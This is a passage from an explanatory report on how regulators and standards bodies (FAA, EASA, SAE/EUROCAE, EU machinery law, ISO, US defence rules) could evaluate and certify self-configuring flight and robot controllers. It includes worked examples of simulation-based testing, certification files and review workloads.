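Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use paired tests to correct a simulator's bias. They run a small number of cases both on hardware and in simulation, average the hardware result minus the simulated one, and add that average to the result of a much larger set of simulations. Suppose 94 per cent of 2,000 simulated aircraft fly safely. The makers then build 60 of them, and 51 fly safely, compared with 57 of the same 60 in simulation. The simulated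 success rate for these 60 is 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for the 2,000 is 84 per cent.

The benefit of simulation depends on how well the simulator predicts individual cases. If six aircraft flew in simulation but crashed in reality, and all other results agree, the typical error is about 3.9 points, compared with 4.6 for the 60 real tests alone. If instead eight aircraft flew only in simulation and two flew only in reality, the average correction is the same, but the error rises to about 5.1 points, so the makers would do better to ignore the simulation.

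In tests with a real arm picking up objects, Badithela and colleagues used simulation to save 20 to 25 per cent of the hardware trials, or slightly more, when the correlation between paired simulation and hardware results was 0.59 or 0.72. In another set of tests the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation saved no trials. A tester should therefore run some paired tests before deciding how many real aircraft the simulations can replace.

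## What regulators and standards ask for

Approval of a self-configuring controller depends on its test results, whether the rules let its behaviour change after approval, who has to assess it, and which changes require a new assessment.

Some aircraft that could carry the four-rotor box need no certificate. Part 107 of the US aviation regulations lets people fly most drones under 55 pounds without one, although the pilot must check before each flight that the drone is safe to fly. Certification matters for heavier aircraft and riskier flights. Factory machines and weapons have their own rules.

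### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a non-binding plan published in July 2024, divides AI systems by when they learn. A learned system finishes its training before release and stays fixed in operation, while a learning system keeps changing.

Developers of a learned system may collect data in service and train a new version, but each version must go through safety assurance before anyone uses it. This is impossible for a learning system because it keeps changing in use, so the evidence has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggested that learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. It gave these systems a lower priority and expected them to remain at the research stage for more than three years. For learned systems whose failure would have serious consequences,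 it thought regulators might agree on common methods in three to five years.

The Delft box is a learning system under these definitions because it fits its parameters while the aircraft is falling. Its makers could instead have it learn on the ground, with the aircraft tethered, then lock the result and fly only with that. Each locked program would then resemble a new version of a learned system. Every version would still need assurance, but there would be time to provide it. However, tethered learning would miss effects that appear only in free flight.

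Skild AI's network is harder to classify. It can adapt without changing its weights, so an assessor who checked only for weight changes would miss most of the adaptation. An assessor might also treat the Delft box's least-squares fit as ordinary adaptive control and not as AI. Approving the box would then involve the difficulties with conventional software approval that Jacklin and Wilkinson described.

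The FAA holds the designer and the maintainer accountable for an AI system unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. When automation takes over a person's task, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer. The makers of a controller that generates its own program therefore could not avoid responsibility for a crash by arguing that nobody wrote the program that caused it.

The agency is also exploring an alternative to the usual process, called the Overarching Properties. A developer would argue for three of them:

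- Intent: the stated behaviour is what the users need.
- Correctness: the system behaves as stated in the conditions it will meet.
- Innocuity: anything the system does beyond its stated behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA considers innocuity, which means that the parts of a system nobody asked for are not dangerous, the largest challenge for AI. If a generator only tunes a known control law, developers can list most of the side effects in advance. If it also creates the program's structure, they would have to show that no unrequested routine is dangerous, including routines it has not generated yet.

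### The aviation standard for machine learning

Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard called both ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still a draft in late October 2026. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave 31 December. Some delay was likely because the first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

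According to the slides, which describe the seventh draft, the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. Models must be trained before release and may not adapt afterwards. The draft also excludes information security and human factors, and developers cannot use it for functions above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels.

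These limits exclude the Delft box, which learns in operation. The shared walking network that Ai and colleagues trained is relevant because the same training method could produce an aircraft controller. The network appears to qualify, since it learned by imitating examples and then stayed fixed, but those examples came from expert policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second edition. EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027. Until then, an assessor would have to decide whether the expert policies are only a source of data or part of the system under assessment.

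Whether software falls within the level limit depends partly on the aircraft. EUROCAE notes that a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A on a large passenger aircraft but may need only level C on many small ones. For small drones, the FAA suggests that even level D may be enough for a system that could cause loss of control. The standard could therefore cover a learned flight controller on a light aircraft but not on an airliner.

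In the draft, the committee treats learned models and the data processing they need as one unit, the machine learning constituent. This approach would help with any generated controller. For a controller like the box, the unit would include the filters and the correction for the sensor's position, because an error in either could make the result wrong even if the learned part were perfect.

### EASA's proposals

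The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with formal rules but has not finished them. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

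In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI, based on the role of the human user:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without any link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Acts under a person's oversight |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time |

The November proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A controller that has to stop a tumble before the aircraft lands probably belongs at level 3, because a person would have no time to intervene. EASA first extended its guidance to level 3, and to reinforcement learning, in a draft concept paper in June 2026.

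EASA also gives a rule of thumb for AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, organisations that rely on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA wrote this rule for these tools, not for onboard software, but the same reasoning fits a generator well.

### Machinery in the EU

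The EU's new machinery law, Regulation 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It will cover a modular factory arm like IMPROV, but not aircraft. Unusually, it has provisions specifically for machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

The maker must set the limits of each safety function in a risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. The machine may still learn in other ways. For example, an arm might start with a wide margin for error in its braking model and later refit the model from its own test stops. Widening the margin should cause no legal difficulty, but before the arm narrows it, the maker needs evidence that the smaller margin is still safe. The risk assessment must also cover how the maker intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.

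An outside assessor, called a notified body, must examine machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform safety functions. The maker has a choice of three procedures:

- The notified body examines one example of the type, and the maker ensures that the rest match it.
- The notified body approves and audits the maker's whole quality system.
- The notified body examines each unit separately.

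The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps training in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one with fixed weights does. IMPROV's safety check calculates its results from stored module data without machine learning, so it may fall outside the provision. A maker can also keep the learned program out of the safety function and have a conventional safety controller limit it. That would avoid this ground for mandatory outside assessment, which gives makers a practical reason to use the Simplex design.

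The regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the maker must ensure that these records last for one year. A record of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years. It is debatable whether a program the machine writes for itself counts as an upload. Treating it as one is the cautious choice, since investigators would otherwise have no record of which program was running.

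A change after sale becomes a "substantial modification" only if it meets several conditions:

1. The maker did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's legal duties for the part of the machine that the change affects, but a private person who modifies a machine for their own use does not. The list of admissible bodies therefore affects who is legally responsible. Swapping one listed module for another is a change the maker planned, so it should not count as a substantial modification. A factory that adds an unlisted module heavy enough to tip the arm over may become the legal manufacturer.

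The AI Act adds a second set of requirements. As adopted in 2024, it allows a high-risk system to keep learning after approval, without a new assessment, if the provider defined the changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This provision comes closer than anything in the other laws to approving a generator along with its future programs. EU legislators revisited the Act's timetable and its overlap with machinery law in 2026, so makers need to work from the amended text.

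The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers who follow it are presumed to meet the Act's quality-management requirements. Following the standard does not replace evidence about the machine, because a well-run company can still make an unsafe robot arm.

### Robot standards

ISO 10218:2025 is a voluntary standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's maker, and Part 2 is for the integrator, who builds the robot into a working installation and assesses the risks there. The user of a modular arm may do some of both jobs each time they reassemble it.

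The standard's treatment of stopping is hard to apply to an arm that can be rearranged. A robot maker normally supplies stopping times and distances so that the integrator can place barriers or sensors, but an arm with 4,096 possible arrangements has no single stopping distance. The maker could publish the longest, which would waste space around most arrangements, or have the arm calculate the distance for its current arrangement. That calculation would then be part of the safety evidence, and it would depend on the stored module data.

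ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have also published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It contains guidance but no requirements, and the two organisations have been developing a specification, TS 22440, to follow it. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional measures, and no known measures are sufficient for the third.

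The report also considers whether a system uses AI to perform a safety function, to help engineers develop one, or in a part isolated so that it cannot affect one. The first two uses overlap in a self-configuring controller, because its generator does a development tool's job inside the finished product. The safest reading is that the stricter treatment applies, since no engineer reviews the generator's output before the machine uses it.

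### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing against adaptive opponents. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field.

If a weapon changes after its initial operational testing, developers must test it again to show that the change has not weakened its safety features. The directive includes changes in the system's operating state that result from machine learning. Taken literally, this rule might require new tests after every launch of an armed aircraft with the Delft box, because every launch produces new parameters. The developers could argue that they had already tested the full range of parameters and that a new set within that range is not a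 new operating state. This argument would be much weaker for a generator that also changes the program's structure.

The table compares the main rules and proposals:

| Rules and status | May behaviour change after approval? | Who assesses it? | What triggers a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, a plan from 2024 | Only through new versions, with no accepted method for learning in operation | The designer supplies evidence to the FAA | Each new version |
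| ARP6983/ED-324, a draft | No | The developer, subject to the authority's approval | A change to the model, as with other software |
| EASA's proposals, not yet final | No final rule | The applicant supplies evidence to the authority | No final rule, but applicants should explain how they will manage changes |
| EU machinery regulation, from January 2027 | Yes, within the limits in the risk assessment | A notified body for self-evolving safety functions | A substantial modification |
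| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Yes, with new testing | Defence testers and, for many weapons, senior officials | Any later change, including one caused by machine learning |

### A certification file for the four-rotor aircraft

If the makers want approval to use the box on certified aircraft, the FAA says existing regulations already require them to show that it performs its intended function and that any failures have acceptable consequences. No current rule specifies what evidence to submit for a controller that writes its own program. The table therefore separates what the makers must already provide from what is inferred from the known weaknesses of self-configuration.

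| Part of the file | Contents for the four-rotor box | Existing rules demand | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible bodies | Four upward-facing rotors, motor lags of 15 to 60 milliseconds, thrust at least 1.2 times the weight, and no two motors with nearly the same effect | Operating conditions and limitations | A list that covers aircraft the makers have never seen |
| Claims about the generator | Correct signs, a limit on the error in the whole table G, and a longest time to finish the fit | Requirements and a safety assessment | A claim about every program it could produce |
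| Checks on each program | Gains between 6.5 and 26 per second, hover commands between 20 and 80 per cent, and a prediction test on data left out of the fit | Verification of the software | Repeating the checks for every new program |
| Evidence for the monitor | Power off within 50 milliseconds of detecting a fault, with tests of sensor failures and delays | Verification to the required assurance level | Proof that it works without the self-model |
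| Test results by body | Launches, crashes and refusals for each aircraft, with a separate record for held-out aircraft | Test evidence | Sampling bodies and reporting them separately |
| Program log | Parameters, sensor readings, software version, parts list and the result of each check | Records of the approved design | A record of every generated program |
| Change triggers | A list of the results to redo after each type of change | Approval of design changes | Triggers based on measured changes in the body |
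| Responsibilities | Named duties for the makers, part suppliers, installer and operator | Responsibility for the design and for maintenance | An agreed division for parts that users add |

The test results could be the most expensive part of the file to produce. A company could probably afford to test the 62 aircraft from the earlier calculation if they were small drones, but not if they were large. For large aircraft, it would have to narrow the list of bodies or rely more on proofs and the monitor.

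The monitor's evidence needs particular care because the claim is limited. The FAA plans to ask why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the main system. The power cut-off cannot be the main system because it cannot fly the aircraft. An aircraft without power may also fall on someone, so the file has to combine the cut-off with a limit on where the aircraft may fly, such as only over areas without people.

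The log would need little storage. The box takes 2,000 sets of readings a second, or 900 in 450 milliseconds. If each set contains six sensor values, four rotor speeds and four motor commands, stored in four bytes each, one launch produces about 50 kilobytes. Ten launches a day for five years would fill less than one gigabyte. After an accident, investigators could use the log to replay the fit and compare the result with the logged program.

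The change triggers should include events that no mechanic reports, such as a cracked propeller. For example, the box could require a new check if a motor's fitted effect changes by more than 10 per cent between launches. The makers would have to set the threshold using data from repeated launches of the same healthy aircraft, because otherwise ordinary variation in the fit could ground it.

The conventional triggers for approval would still apply. Under US rules for certified aircraft, a design change is major if it has an appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or operation, among other characteristics. Attaching a heavy camera off-centre could easily count as a major change, even if the controller adapts to it perfectly. Successful adaptation is evidence that the aircraft can fly with the camera, but the owner still needs approval for the change.

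### When a user attaches a new part

The admissible list is a sensible starting point for dividing responsibility. If a user fits a listed propeller as instructed and the box generates a dangerous program, the fault is in the generator or its checks, so the makers should be held responsible. If the propeller's supplier provided a false data sheet, the supplier shares the blame. But the makers could have foreseen this, so their checks should compare the data sheet with the measured thrust.

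An unlisted part puts more responsibility on the person who fits it, which is fair only if they can tell that the part is unlisted. A warning on page 80 of a manual is weak protection if the box still works with the part and flies normally. An on-screen warning that the user can dismiss with one button is not enough either, because they can dismiss it without assessing the part. The box should not fly until someone with the authority to approve the part has done so, and it should log that person's name.

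Some parts can be on the list individually but not together, because an aircraft may have enough thrust to carry a heavy battery or a large camera but not both. The makers can't expect a user to work out which parts can be combined, so the list should cover complete aircraft as well as parts. The box could then check the whole aircraft by measuring its thrust relative to its weight before it leaves the tether.

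Courts may divide responsibility differently from certifiers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A person who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market or into service can become liable as a manufacturer. Makers who invite users to attach new parts would struggle to argue that an expected attachment was outside their control.

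### Approving the generator or each configuration

The strongest reason to approve the generator once is the number of configurations that would otherwise need review. Suppose 5,000 aircraft carry the box and each has a part changed four times a year. At two hours each, the resulting 20,000 reviews would take 40,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about 25 people. Owners would be tempted to skip the review after a small change, and reviewers who almost never find a fault may stop looking carefully.

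Regulators routinely approve a product type and then let a company make many copies, and Althoff and colleagues propose something similar for IMPROV. Because a generator's programs are meant to differ, unlike copies of an ordinary product, a single approval is reasonable only if the evidence covers the whole admissible range and the controller can reliably detect when it is outside that range.

A reviewer who approves each configuration examines the machine that will actually operate. A test that physically rotated the sensors on the assembled Proton rocket could have revealed the inverted ones, but an approval of the sensor design could not. With this review, the list of admissible bodies need not be perfect, because the reviewer can find a problem that its writers overlooked. Under EASA's rule of thumb, full and independent verification of every program might even remove the need to qualify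 the generator.

A safety check can miss many more dangerous programs if it relies on the same self-model as the program generator. Suppose the generator produces a dangerous program for 1 in 100 configurations and a separate check catches 90 per cent of them. A dangerous program then gets through for 1 in 1,000 configurations. But if half the dangerous programs come from errors in the self-model and the check uses that self-model too, it will miss all of that half. Even if it still catches 90 per cent of the rest, the rate rises to 5.5 in 1,000. An independent check needs its own measurement, such as an outside camera or a second sensor that a person has confirmed is the right way up.

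Combining the two makes sense for machines that can stay still while they configure themselves. An authority would approve the generator, the automatic checks and the admissible list together. Each new configuration would then have to pass the checks while the machine was tethered or in an empty cell, and a person would review only those that failed or included an unlisted part. If 2 per cent of the 20,000 configurations needed a review, the review work would fall from 40,000 hours a year to 800.

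The Delft box in its original form cannot use this arrangement, because it generates its program in mid-air. Its makers would need either a much stronger case for the generator or permission to launch it only in places where a crash would hurt nobody.
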